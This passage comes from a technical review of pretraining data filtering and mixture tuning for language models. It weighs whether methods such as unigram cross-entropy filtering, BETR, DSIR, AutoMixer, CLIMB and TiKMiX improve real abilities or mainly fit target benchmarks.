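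Data scarcity explains part of this result. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so long training runs repeated them very many times. Mohri and colleagues also mainly measured loss on three collections of text, whereas the BETR team measured accuracy on the targeted benchmarks. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to estimate that the whole raw crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake its lightly cleaned version at about $10^{30}$ operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, so filtering should remain worthwhile for some time.

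Scarcity would also affect BETR. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens, so the run of 1.4 trillion tokens must have gone through it more than twice. A run of 15 trillion tokens would need about 24 passes, or about eight if the developer kept the top 30%.

The BETR team hopes that at larger scales, lighter filtering and more diverse targets could remove the conflict between specialised and general ability. Keeping more of the pool brings the data closer to its natural distribution and should restore some of the pages that a strict filter discards. But the team compared filtering rates only by accuracy on Core, and tested on Noncore only with models trained on 10% of the pool. Nobody has yet shown that training on the 30% of the pool most similar to Core would reverse the losses in mathematics and reading.

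## Is the gain a match of vocabulary or something deeper?

When a developer selects web pages that resemble a benchmark, the model trains on more text about the benchmark's subjects. The benchmark's words also appear more often in the training data, whatever the pages say about them. A model trained on pages full of "magnet" and "evaporate" may do better on a school science test because it has learned some science, or partly because the wording of the answers is more familiar.

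BPB, the score that guides many mixture searches, cannot distinguish a vocabulary match from a deeper gain. It improves whenever the words of the correct answer become more probable, even if the wrong answers gain just as much probability. Accuracy is harder to improve this way, because the model has to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

*Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (Chung and Kim, 2026) proposes a simple measure of how well a training corpus matches a benchmark's vocabulary. A longer, retitled version, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim and colleagues), also uses the measure to select training data.

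### Unigram cross-entropy

Let $Q(w)$ be the share of a benchmark's words that are the word $w$, and let $P(w)$ be that word's share of the training corpus. The unigram cross-entropy (UCE) is

$$\mathrm{UCE}(Q, P) = -\sum_w Q(w) \log_2 P(w).$$

A lower value means a closer match. Suppose a benchmark contains only three words, and two corpora use them at the following rates. The rest of each corpus consists of other words.

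| Word | Share of the benchmark | Share of corpus A | Share of corpus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| plant | 1/4 | 1/1,024 | 1/4,096 |
| light | 1/4 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |

Corpus A has a UCE of $\tfrac12 \times 4 + \tfrac14 \times 10 + \tfrac14 \times 10 = 7$ bits. Corpus B uses "plant" a quarter as often, which raises its UCE to 7.5 bits. If a corpus used all three words twice as often, its UCE would fall by one bit.

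UCE ignores word order, so shuffling the words in every sentence of a corpus would leave it unchanged. It equals the entropy of $Q$, which depends only on the benchmark, plus the KL divergence between $Q$ and $P$. UCE can therefore rank corpora for one benchmark, but its values for different benchmarks aren't comparable.

### Comparing whole corpora

Kim and colleagues first trained models with 400 million, 1.3 billion and 3.4 billion parameters on up to 60 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, DCLM or C4. They also trained the smallest model on OpenWebText. The table shows the largest model's results on two of the ten benchmarks, with UCE in bits and accuracy in per cent.

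| Corpus | ARC-Easy: UCE | ARC-Easy: accuracy | HellaSwag: UCE | HellaSwag: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 73.7 | 11.21 | 46.6 |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.2 | 11.06 | 48.5 |
| C4 | 11.65 | 60.8 | 11.04 | 49.0 |

Of the three corpora, FineWeb-Edu is the best for school science and the worst for HellaSwag. For this model, UCE ranked the corpora correctly on all ten benchmarks, including these. A single measure of data quality could not do this, because the best corpus differs between benchmarks. Nearly every benchmark word appears somewhere in each corpus, so the differences come from how often the words appear.

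The ten correct rankings are closer to three separate confirmations than to ten, because the tests put the corpora in only three different orders. The five science and knowledge tests share one order, HellaSwag and PIQA share a second, and the other three tests share a third. The rankings on two of the tests are also weak evidence, because MMLU scores were between 23.8% and 25.2%, about what guessing would give, and the three corpora were within a point of one another on SocialIQA, a test about social situations.

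UCE also predicts the order of the scores much better than the gaps between them. On ARC-Easy, DCLM's UCE is 0.35 bits higher than FineWeb-Edu's, and its accuracy is 3.5 points lower. C4's UCE is only 0.10 bits higher than DCLM's, but its accuracy is 9.4 points lower.

A good vocabulary match is also far from enough for a high score. A 400-million-parameter model trained on 8.5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 57.0% on ARC-Easy, 17 points below the largest model, although their training sets had the same UCE. Chung and Kim suggested that larger training sets help because each benchmark word appears more times in total, which may contribute, but larger sets also contain more of everything else.

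### Choosing documents by their words

Different corpora differ in many ways besides vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues next varied the match within one corpus. They pooled the words of seven target tasks: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, SciQ, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SWAG (another test of choosing what happens next). They then scored each document by how much UCE would change if they removed it. For a document of $L$ words in a much larger corpus of $T$ words, the change is approximately

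$$\Delta H \approx \frac{L}{T \ln 2}\left(\overline{Q/P} - 1\right),$$

where $\overline{Q/P}$ is the average of $Q(w)/P(w)$ over the document's words. If the average is above 1, removing the document would worsen the match, so the filter tends to keep it. It discards the documents with the lowest scores.

Kim and colleagues trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from DCLM, keeping between 20% and 100% of the documents. The accuracies are averages over three random seeds.

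| Documents kept | UCE on the targets | Seven target tasks | Four other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.08 | 58.9% | 46.6% |
| 80% | 10.93 | 61.0% | 46.0% |
| 60% | 10.87 | 61.9% | 47.3% |
| 40% | 10.84 | 62.2% | 46.3% |
| 20% | 10.80 | 62.5% | 46.2% |

Target accuracy rose almost linearly as the match improved, by about 14 points per bit ($r = -0.997$). Accuracy on the other tasks showed no trend. On FineWeb-Edu, the slope was about 8 points per bit, and most of the change was again on the target tasks.

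The slope can give an exaggerated impression, because the whole DCLM experiment covers only 0.27 bits. Over that range, the targets' words became about 21% more common on average and accuracy rose by 3.6 points. A correlation across five points is also easy to obtain when both quantities change steadily as the filter tightens. Anything else that changed this way, such as the mix of subjects, would have correlated with accuracy too.

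More than half of the gain came from dropping the worst-matching fifth of the documents. The filter may have helped mainly by removing junk, such as lists of product codes. But removing junk should improve scores on most tests, and scores on the other four tasks stayed flat. That counts against this explanation, provided those tasks were able to show an improvement.

### Against random selection, DSIR and BETR

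Kim and colleagues compared the UCE filter, set to keep 20% of documents, with two other methods of selecting data for the same seven tasks. One was BETR, which selects documents by their similarity in meaning to benchmark examples. The other was DSIR, which Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*.

DSIR also works with word counts, but it includes pairs of neighbouring words. It assigns every word and pair $n$ to one of 10,000 groups and estimates how common each group is in the target text ($P_t$) and in the raw corpus ($P_s$). Each document's weight $w(x)$ is given by

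$$\log w(x) = \sum_{n \in x} \log \frac{P_t(n)}{P_s(n)},$$

and documents with larger weights are more likely to enter the training set. Xie and colleagues had already found that closeness in these counts goes with better results. Across eight ways of choosing data for further training of RoBERTa, an older language model, the correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning was 0.82.

The next table shows average accuracy in per cent for 3.33-billion-parameter models trained on 70 billion tokens. The other four tasks are LAMBADA, CommonsenseQA, BoolQ and SocialIQA.

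| Selection | DCLM: seven targets | DCLM: four others | FineWeb-Edu: seven targets | FineWeb-Edu: four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 48.8 | 62.8 | 44.9 |
| DSIR | 63.0 | 46.2 | 62.8 | 43.4 |
| BETR | 65.5 | 43.7 | 63.2 | 41.1 |
| UCE filter | 66.3 | 49.6 | 64.6 | 45.6 |

The UCE filter did best on the targets and did not harm the other tasks. DSIR's poor result comes largely from a bias toward short documents. The terms in its sum are negative on average, so longer documents typically get lower weights. This bias didn't matter in the original experiments, where every example was 256 tokens long. When Kim and colleagues replaced the sum with an average, DSIR came within about half a point of the UCE filter on the targets at this size.

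BETR beat random selection on the target tasks but scored lower on the other tasks, by 5.1 points with DCLM and 3.8 with FineWeb-Edu. Nearly all of the loss was on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's final word. The DCLM model's score there fell from 65.8% to 46.6%. LAMBADA was one of the ten main targets in the original BETR experiments, so this weakness could not show up in the usual average. A hint of it appears in the single-target results in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, where the model aimed only at SciQ scored 57.9% on LAMBADA, compared with 74.0% for the model aimed at all ten benchmarks.

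### Swapping the targets

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues swapped the roles of the two sets of tasks. They selected documents to match BoolQ, SocialIQA and LAMBADA, and this new selection replaced more than half of the documents previously chosen from FineWeb-Edu. They then trained new 3.33-billion-parameter models and tested them on both sets of tasks.

| Documents selected for | DCLM: first seven | DCLM: other three | FineWeb-Edu: first seven | FineWeb-Edu: other three |
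|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seven tasks | 66.3 | 59.4 | 64.6 | 53.9 |
| Other three tasks | 61.3 | 59.6 | 61.1 | 54.5 |
| Neither (random) | 63.0 | 58.4 | 62.8 | 52.6 |

Selecting for the three tasks lowered accuracy on the other seven by 1.7 points on both corpora. Kim and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that benchmark-like text doesn't help with every benchmark. But selecting for the seven tasks raised accuracy on the other three by 1.0 and 1.3 points, almost as much as selecting for those three. This seems to conflict with the main result, in which the gain was mostly confined to the target tasks.

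The apparent conflict comes mostly from which tasks the four-task average includes. The models selected for the first seven tasks are the same as in the main comparison, and the test suite differs only in that CommonsenseQA is missing. Every model scored about 20% on CommonsenseQA, which is chance level for five options, so it could not show any effect. BoolQ is nearly as uninformative, since always answering "yes" would score about 62%, and most of these models were close to that.

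LAMBADA was the most sensitive of the four tests, and the UCE filter raised its score in every setting, by 2.0 to 3.7 points. With 1.34-billion-parameter models on DCLM, LAMBADA rose 3.7 points while BoolQ, where scores also varied widely between seeds, fell 4.2 points, so the average hid a real improvement. The flat scores in the retention experiment come from the same four tests, so they are weak evidence that the filter helps only its targets.

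Vocabulary may explain the gain on LAMBADA, since its passages come from novels, and HellaSwag and SWAG, which mostly describe people doing things, supply 84% of the words in the seven-task target. Document length is another possible cause. The documents that the filter chose from DCLM were almost 50% longer than random ones, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can use a long passage. DSIR, which selected short documents, lowered the LAMBADA score by 9.6 points in the larger DCLM model, and correcting for length recovered more than half of that loss.

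The filter also kept its advantage when the models saw five worked examples before each question. At the larger model size, its lead over random selection on the seven target tasks was 3.0 points with DCLM and 1.2 with FineWeb-Edu, compared with 3.3 and 1.8 without examples. If the gain came mainly from familiarity with the tests' format, five examples should have removed more of it. On the four other tasks, the filter led by 0.9 to 1.7 points in all four combinations of corpus and model size.

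### Copied questions and a larger model

Copies of test questions in the training data could improve both the match and the scores. To check, Kim and colleagues removed the 0.13% of DCLM documents that shared a run of 13 words with any of 12 benchmarks. They then selected documents again and retrained the 1.34-billion-parameter models. The filter's lead over random selection on the targets fell from 4.13 points to 3.40. Most of the drop came from a half-point rise in the random baseline, which is within the usual variation between runs.

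They also removed the overlapping questions from the tests, leaving the training data unchanged. The lead changed by at most 0.05 points. Exact copies therefore explain little of the gain, though neither check would detect reworded questions.

The target word counts included the benchmarks' test items. Counting words only in the training examples changed no selection's UCE by more than 0.013 bits, a very small difference, which suggests that the test items weren't essential. However, Kim and colleagues didn't select documents and train again with those counts.

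In one experiment, Kim and colleagues started with a much larger model, with 30 billion parameters, that had finished its first stage of pretraining. The usual second stage used about 2 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other data. They replaced the web text with a UCE-filtered subset and trained for only 200 billion tokens.

| Training | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 71.2% | 44.5% |
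| Usual second stage, 2 trillion tokens | 75.6% | 48.6% |
| Filtered second stage, 200 billion tokens | 74.3% | 48.8% |

With a tenth of the tokens, the filtered version matched the usual one on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and achieved 70% of the usual version's gain on MMLU. However, no model was trained on the unfiltered mixture for the same 200 billion tokens. The first tenth of a new training stage may well bring most of its benefit with or without a filter, so the result doesn't show how much the filter contributed. The result also comes from a single run.

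### Wording or subject matter?

Chung and Kim concluded in the first version of their paper that many standard benchmarks are "only weakly out-of-distribution", meaning that the tests resemble the training data closely enough for word overlap to predict scores. In the later version, they claim more modestly that scores reflect partly the match in vocabulary and partly the abilities the tests are supposed to measure. The newer experiments support the later claim better.

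Word frequencies also indicate what a document is about. A page that uses "plant", "light" and "oxygen" unusually often is probably about photosynthesis. A filter that favours those words will select science lessons, and a model trained on those lessons can learn the facts as well as the vocabulary. The correlation between UCE and accuracy would be much the same if all the benefit came from those facts.

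Several of the results are hard to explain by word frequency alone. On DCLM, BETR and DSIR both lowered UCE by 0.09 bits relative to random selection. At 1.34 billion parameters, the slope from the retention experiment predicts a gain of about 1.2 points for each. DSIR gained 1.0, but BETR gained 4.1. BETR's gain was larger than the UCE filter's, even though the UCE filter lowered UCE by nearly three times as much. Kim and colleagues also tried a filter based on three-word sequences, which lowered UCE by only two thirds as much as the ordinary filter but produced exactly the same target accuracy.

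The vocabulary explanation could still hold, because the pooled target may be a poor measure of the match for individual tests. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge together supply less than 2% of its words. BETR raised scores on both by more than 8 points at that size while lowering the score on SWAG, which supplies a third of the words. BETR may therefore have matched ARC's vocabulary closely without changing the pooled UCE much. Measuring BETR's selection against each test separately would settle this, but Kim and colleagues report only the pooled figures.

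The UCE filter's gains raise a similar difficulty, because it improved ARC-Challenge by 5.1 points in the larger DCLM model and SWAG by only 2.3, although SWAG contributed almost 50 times as many words to the target. Documents that resemble plain descriptions of everyday events may also contain good explanations, so the filter could have selected a useful style of writing along with the words.

Another comparison provides some evidence against subject matter as the explanation for the gain. Kim and colleagues tried a standard similarity score that gives extra weight to rarer words, which usually reveal more about a text's subject. The score ranked the three main corpora correctly on only one of nine benchmarks, whereas UCE ranked them correctly on all nine. But the score is a crude way to compare whole corpora, and it may have failed for reasons unrelated to subject.

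UCE also failed to order the results on three kinds of test, but only the failure on BLiMP is informative. BLiMP tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one. DCLM had the closest vocabulary match but scored 61.0%, while C4 and FineWeb-Edu scored about 81%. This is understandable, since grammar depends on word order, which UCE ignores. On MathQA, a test of arithmetic word problems with five options per question, the models scored 22% to 23%. On a non-English version of PIQA, which has two options, most scored close to 50%. These scores are too close to guessing to support or refute any explanation.

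The most likely explanation for the gains is that the filters changed both the subjects and the style of the training text, and that vocabulary is a convenient sign of both. If so, much of the improvement is real, though concentrated on the kinds of question the developer targeted. A smaller part may depend on the exact wording of the tests.

Kim and colleagues propose paraphrasing the benchmarks to find out. A researcher would rewrite each question and its options with less common words while keeping the facts and difficulty the same, then retest the filtered and random models. If the filtered model kept its lead, it would probably have learned more about the subject. If the lead shrank as the new wording moved away from the training vocabulary, familiar words would account for part of the original lead. The method works better for everyday questions than for technical ones, because learning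 a word like "photosynthesis" is part of learning the science.

A second test could change the training data instead. Researchers would sort the corpus by topic and format, as Wettig and colleagues did, and apply the UCE filter within each group so that every group kept its original share. If most of the gain disappeared, the filter would have worked mainly by changing the balance of topics and formats. If the gain survived, it would come from differences within the groups, such as clearer explanations or wording closer to the benchmark's, and the paraphrased questions could help to separate those two.

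## Do developers' tuned mixtures hold up on benchmarks they did not tune on?

A tuned mixture selects data less precisely than a document filter such as BETR, so it should improve scores less on its target benchmarks and reduce them less on others. Several developers have published scores on benchmarks they did not tune on, although most of these are similar to the target benchmarks.

### A mixture for a coding model

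Poolside, which develops coding models, chose the data for Laguna XS.2 (May 2026) using a swarm-based system it calls AutoMixer. Laguna XS.2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 33.4 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, Poolside trained about 60 proxies of roughly 0.5 billion parameters, each on about 60 billion tokens, using mixtures drawn from more than 50 groups of datasets. It then fitted separate surrogates for coding, mathematical reasoning, scientific and technical knowledge, common sense and general knowledge, and searched for the mixture with the best weighted sum of predicted scores.

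AutoMixer considered only candidates within a fixed distance of a mixture that Poolside had designed by hand, and a KL penalty also pulled the final choice toward that mixture. This was probably wise, because 60 runs are few for more than 50 groups. Olmix's rule of $3(m+1)$ runs for $m$ groups would give over 150. AutoMixer is therefore closer to correcting a hand-made mixture than to searching all possible mixtures, and staying near that mixture also limits how far it can exploit errors in its surrogates.

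To test the result, Poolside trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens and compared the tuned mixture with the hand-made one. The table gives the relative change in each score.

| Role in the search | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Coding targets | +54% (CruxEval, predicting inputs), +48% (CruxEval, predicting outputs), +43% (HumanEval+), +27% (MultiPL-E), +15% (MBPP+) |
| Other targets | +41% (GSM8K), +25% (MATH), +5% (MMLU) |
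| Held out | +39% (LiveCodeBench), +35% (APTBench), +16% (BigCodeBench) |
| "Commonsense trade-offs" | −0.9% (PIQA), −1.3% (HellaSwag), −1.4% (WinoGrande), −6.8% (ARC-Challenge) |

All three held-out benchmarks are similar to the coding targets. LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems, and BigCodeBench consists of practical tasks that use software libraries. APTBench is slightly less similar, since it tests base models on steps taken from the work of AI agents. The average gain was 37% on the five coding targets and 30% on the held-out tests, so most of the improvement carried over to programming tests that the search had never used. This is good evidence that the gain was not purely benchmark-specific.

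Tuning for several coding tests may have helped. When Baniecki and colleagues tuned a mixture for MBPP alone, the model beat the next best method by nearly 50% on MBPP but by only 15% on HumanEval. The models, data and baselines differ too much for a firm comparison, but a search with one programming target is more likely to favour whatever is peculiar to that test.

The four tests where scores fell have little to do with programming, so the overall pattern is specialisation. However, these tests were not clearly held out. Common sense was one of the abilities that AutoMixer modelled, so the surrogates may well have predicted these losses, and the weights on the abilities, which Poolside does not publish, then made them acceptable. ARC-Challenge, which had the largest loss, is a school science test, so "commonsense" describes it poorly.

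Relative changes make the gains look large compared with the losses. If the model solved 5% of LiveCodeBench with the old mixture, a 39% rise would add about 2 percentage points. If it scored 45% on ARC-Challenge, a 6.8% fall would subtract about 3. These starting scores are invented, because Poolside gives none for this test, but small models tend to score low on contest problems and much higher on multiple-choice questions, so the loss in science could be larger, in points, than the gain on LiveCodeBench.

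The final mixture for XS.2 suits a coding model:

| Data | Share |
|---|---|
| Raw code | 30.6% |
| Synthetic data and text about code | 25.4% |
| Web pages | 25.2% |
| Mathematics | 9.0% |
| Knowledge | 6.6% |
| Instructions, academic papers and books | 3.2% |

Olmo 3's main pretraining mixture, by comparison, was 76% web pages and 7% code. Even so, XS.2's mixture had substantially more web text than the one Poolside had set by hand for Laguna M.1, its earlier and larger model.

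Poolside calls the losses "not surprising" given the objectives it chose. This is a reasonable defence of specialisation, since someone who wants an agent to repair software has little use for a higher HellaSwag score. It fits less well with the company's claim that mastering agentic coding is the key to solving problems in all knowledge work. The 3-billion-parameter test does not support that claim outside mathematics and MMLU, though four multiple-choice benchmarks are hardly a fair test of it.

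The finished base model, XS.2, shows a similar profile. Poolside compared it with three other open base models with a similar number of active parameters. XS.2 scored highest on LiveCodeBench (29.3%, against 24.4% for the next best) and BigCodeBench (53.8%, against 52.0%), the two held-out tests that the comparison repeated. It came third of the four on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro. It also did not lead on either half of CruxEval, where the tuned mixture had brought its largest gains, so its strength in coding is not just an effect of the tests the search targeted. The comparison includes none of the four tests on which scores had fallen.

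### Four tests kept back until release

Ettinger and colleagues planned a stricter check for Olmo 3. They did not run the model on its four held-out benchmarks before release. These are DeepMind Math, LBPP, MMLU Pro and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

If Olmo 3's gains were specific to the development tests, the model should rank lower among its peers on the held-out tests than on the development tests. The next table gives its rank among 12 models of similar size, first for the 7-billion-parameter version and then for the 32-billion-parameter one. The pairing of development and held-out tests is approximate, especially for BBH.

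| Development tests | Held-out test | 7B: development | 7B: held out | 32B: development | 32B: held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | DeepMind Math | 3rd | 8th | 5th | 7th |
| Code | LBPP | 5th | 6th | 6th | 4th |
| Multiple choice, science | MMLU Pro | 8th | 8th | 10th | 7th |
| Multiple choice, other | MMLU Pro | 7th | 8th | 6th | 7th |
| Answers in the model's own words | BBH | 4th | 5th | 3rd | 6th |

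Apart from mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model keeps its rank or drops one place. Even a drop may not count against it, because MMLU Pro and BBH are popular benchmarks that other developers may have tuned on, while Ettinger and colleagues held them out.

Olmo 3 fell from third on the mathematics development tests to eighth on DeepMind Math because five models that had trailed it moved ahead, two of them by less than two points. One of the five, Gaperon, came last of the 12 models on the development tests and second on DeepMind Math. Among the 11 models other than Olmo 3, rankings on the two kinds of mathematics test have a correlation of only 0.36, or 0.70 without Gaperon. The corresponding figure for code is 0.87. DeepMind Math consists of automatically generated exercises, while the development tests are mostly word problems and competition problems, so a model can be good at one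 kind and poor at the other.

The team's previous 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, shows the same weakness. It came seventh on the development tests and last on DeepMind Math, also a fall of five places. Both models trained on the same 10.7 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics. The makers of that data had judged it by how much it raised GSM8K scores. For Olmo 3, the team then considered 25 sources of mathematical data in 80 short training trials, which it reports mainly as gains on GSM8K and MATH, and used five of the sources in the final data. With that much selection on two benchmarks, some of the gain is very likely specific to their kind of problem.

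Still, Olmo 3 is better at mathematics than OLMo 2. Its average on the mathematics development tests rose by 13.0 points, and its DeepMind Math score rose by 7.5. Its code scores rose by 20.3 points on the development tests and 14.0 on LBPP. MMLU Pro rose by 4.2 points, more than either group of multiple-choice development tests. BBH rose by 13.9 points, although the average on tests that the model answers in its own words barely changed. This suggests that BBH has more in common with mathematics and code than with the tests beside it in the table.

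These results don't isolate the effect of the pretraining mixture, because Olmo 3 was then trained on another 100 billion tokens of very different data, a stage called "midtraining". About 19% of that data was synthetic mathematics, and the rest included code, questions with answers, instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning. In one trial, the team left the mathematics, code and reasoning data out of this stage, and the model averaged 27.5% on the mathematics tests, compared with 57.3% with the final midtraining data. The lower score would have put Olmo 3 eleventh of the 12 models instead of third, with the same pretraining mixture.

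The tuned mixture also played little part in midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues tried the topic shares their search had found for web pages, but dropped them because the results were no better than with the natural distribution. Architecture, training length and the repetition of high-quality pages also differ between Olmo 3 and its rivals. The four held-out tests are therefore good evidence about the whole training recipe but weak evidence about any single part of it. The only direct comparison of the tuned web mixture with the natural distribution used 1-billion-parameter models and development tasks.

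### Smaller searches with separate test scores

CLIMB allows a cleaner comparison because its models differ only in their final 40 billion training tokens. Diao and colleagues searched for a mixture using only validation questions from the three target benchmarks, then tested it on those benchmarks' test questions and on three other benchmarks. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter models' percentage accuracy.

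| Benchmark | In the search? | Random mixture | RegMix | CLIMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Yes | 74.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| ARC-Easy | Yes | 70.2 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 62.9 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | No | 37.1 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| WinoGrande | No | 60.8 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| SocialIQA | No | 42.5 | 42.2 | 43.4 |

CLIMB beat the random mixture by an average of 2.5 points on the benchmarks used in the search and 2.4 on the others. Diao and colleagues conclude that optimising for a few core tasks can transfer "essential reasoning capabilities" to a broader range of problems, but the range they tested is not very broad. More than half of the held-out gain comes from ARC-Challenge, which contains the harder questions from the same collection as ARC-Easy. On WinoGrande and SocialIQA, which test common sense in other ways, the average gain was 1.7 points. CLIMB's lead over RegMix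 was also similar on the two sets of benchmarks, at 1.2 and 0.9 points, but differences this small could easily come from chance.

Diao and colleagues later trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens of the chosen mixture and compared it with Meta's Llama 3.2 on 12 benchmarks. The CLIMB model led by 4.1 points on the three benchmarks used in the search and by 1.3 on the other nine. It led by 4.0 points on OpenBookQA but trailed by 1.2 on RACE, a reading test, and by 3.9 on LAMBADA, where BETR had also done worse in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Choosing data for short questions about science and everyday life may well weaken a model's use of longer passages. But Llama 3.2 differs from the CLIMB model in much more than its mixture, so this comparison cannot establish that the choice of data is the cause.

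Wang and colleagues tested TiKMiX on five "in-domain" benchmarks and four "out-of-domain" ones. They had used the in-domain benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, the two ARC tests and TriviaQA) to measure each data domain's influence. They compared RegMix with TiKMiX-D, the simpler version of their method, and TiKMiX-M, which refines TiKMiX-D's mixture using a surrogate model fitted to influence scores. The table shows how many percentage points each version scored above (+) or below (−) RegMix.

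| Benchmark | Group | TiKMiX-M, 1B | TiKMiX-D, 1B | TiKMiX-D, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | In-domain | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| HellaSwag | In-domain | +0.6 | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| ARC-Easy | In-domain | +4.5 | +3.1 | −0.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | In-domain | +5.1 | +3.8 | +0.8 |
| TriviaQA | In-domain | +1.5 | +1.9 | −1.1 |
| PIQA | Out-of-domain | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| OpenBookQA | Out-of-domain | +0.4 | +0.4 | +2.2 |
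| BoolQ | Out-of-domain | +3.3 | +2.4 | – |
| MathQA | Out-of-domain | +0.9 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

After 1 trillion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model trained with TiKMiX-M led by an average of 2.4 points on the first group and 1.45 on the second. More than half of the second lead comes from BoolQ, but every model compared scored between 56% and 62% on that test, no better than a model that always answers "yes". MathQA scores are only slightly above guessing. The informative held-out tests are therefore PIQA and OpenBookQA, where the lead averages 0.8 points.

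OpenBookQA tests elementary science, as ARC does, but TiKMiX-M gained only 0.4 points on it, compared with 4.5 and 5.1 on the ARC tests. If the mixture had taught the model more science in general, its OpenBookQA score should have risen further, so part of the ARC gain may be specific to ARC. Alternatively, OpenBookQA may be too noisy to show the improvement, since it has only 500 test questions.

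The pattern reverses at 7 billion parameters. TiKMiX-D had no average lead on the in-domain tests (0.04 points) but led by 1.1 points on the three out-of-domain tests that Wang and colleagues reported. They describe this as a significant improvement on both groups, which the in-domain scores do not support. The out-of-domain lead cannot be transfer from better in-domain scores, because those scores did not improve. Two thirds of the lead comes from OpenBookQA, where 2.2 points is 11 questions. The method also rewards a varied mixture, which could help on tests outside the search, but chance explains the lead at least as well.

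### A headline gain with nothing held out

Olmix has the largest headline gain of the general-purpose searches, an 11.6% improvement over the natural distribution for 1-billion-parameter models. But Chen and colleagues measured this gain as average bits per byte on the same 52 tasks that the search had optimised.

The gain is still substantial. A fall in BPB from 0.85 to 0.75, for example, makes a correct answer ten bytes long twice as probable. The best of the mixtures that reused earlier results also matched the natural distribution's final score in about a third of the training steps. The method therefore does what it was designed to do, but these results don't establish whether the models improved at anything the 52 tasks do not measure.

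Chen and colleagues could have run a held-out test with very little extra work. Because Olmix has a separate surrogate for each task, they could have removed one benchmark's tasks, searched again with the remaining surrogates, trained one more 1-billion-parameter model and scored it on the missing benchmark, all without a new swarm. Removing GSM8K would test transfer to similar mathematics problems, since the MATH tasks would remain, while removing every mathematics task would test transfer to a different ability.

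### Comparing the results

The table lists the studies' results on their target benchmarks and on other tests. Because the units differ, the table is more useful for seeing how much of each gain carried over to other tests than for judging which method works best.

| Study | Model and baseline | Targets | Other tests | Distance from the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* | 3B, against a hand-made mixture | +37% on coding (relative) | +30% on three tests, −2.6% on four (relative) | The three gains are in coding or agent tasks, the four losses in common sense and science |
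| Olmo 3, by Ettinger and colleagues | 7B, ranked among 12 models | 3rd in mathematics, 5th in code | 8th in mathematics, 6th in code | Same abilities, but a test of the whole recipe |
| CLIMB, by Diao and colleagues | 1B, against a random mixture | +2.5 points | +2.4 points | Close: science and common sense |
| TiKMiX-M, by Wang and colleagues | 1B, against RegMix | +2.4 points | +1.45 points, or +0.8 on the two informative tests | Close: science and common sense |
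| TiKMiX-D, by Wang and colleagues | 7B, against RegMix | No change | +1.1 points | Mostly close, with one mathematics test |
| Olmix, by Chen and colleagues | 1B, against the natural distribution | 11.6% improvement in BPB | None | – |

When a tuned mixture clearly raised scores on its target benchmarks, scores on similar held-out benchmarks usually rose too, often by more than half as much. This makes it unlikely that the mixtures merely fitted the quirks of individual benchmarks. There is much less evidence on abilities less closely related to the targets, and the clearest example, Laguna, shows losses.

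The most obvious gap is the lack of repeated training runs. The Laguna, CLIMB and TiKMiX comparisons each give one score per mixture, without estimating how much it would change with a new random seed. Olmo 3 gives some idea of the likely variation, because Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice for the 32-billion-parameter model, changing only the seed, and merged the two models. Judging by the gains they report for the merged model, the two runs differed by about 1.3 points on the mathematics average and by about 3 on one of its three tests. Smaller models and other benchmarks will vary by different amounts, but a held-out lead of 1 point from a single run is weak evidence. Laguna's coding gains are more likely to hold up in repeated runs, because scores rose on all eight coding tests.

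Most of the held-out tests also resemble the targets in form, since they are short questions with one correct answer or short programs that a computer can check. No comparison that isolates the effect of a mixture covers translation, long documents or open-ended writing. The Olmo 3 development suite includes a measure of how well a model predicts difficult words in chatbot conversations, which is closer to ordinary use, but the team used it as a development test.

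None of these studies compared two pretraining mixtures after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. Poolside says its main objective is the agent's performance after post-training, but it reports the tuned mixture's advantage only for base models. The finished XS.2 came second of five open models of similar size on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can repair real software, and fourth on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at the command line. We can't tell what the tuning contributed to these results without a second XS.2 trained on the hand-made mixture.

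Ettinger and colleagues came closest to such a test, although they used it to compare midtraining data. They fine-tuned a model from each of several rounds of development and scored it on the tests they use for finished assistants. Between the first and third rounds, the base model's average rose by 1.0 point, but the fine-tuned model's rose by only 0.1. Between the third and fifth, the base model's average rose by 2.4 points and the fine-tuned model's by 2.0. The base scores alone could not have shown that the first gain would almost disappear after fine-tuning and the second would mostly survive.

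## How can a gain in ability be told from a gain on the test?

When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their midtrained models, one gain in the base scores almost disappeared and a later one mostly remained. To separate such gains more systematically, researchers can either change the test while still measuring the same ability, or keep the test and give every model the same practice first.

### The same ability on a different test

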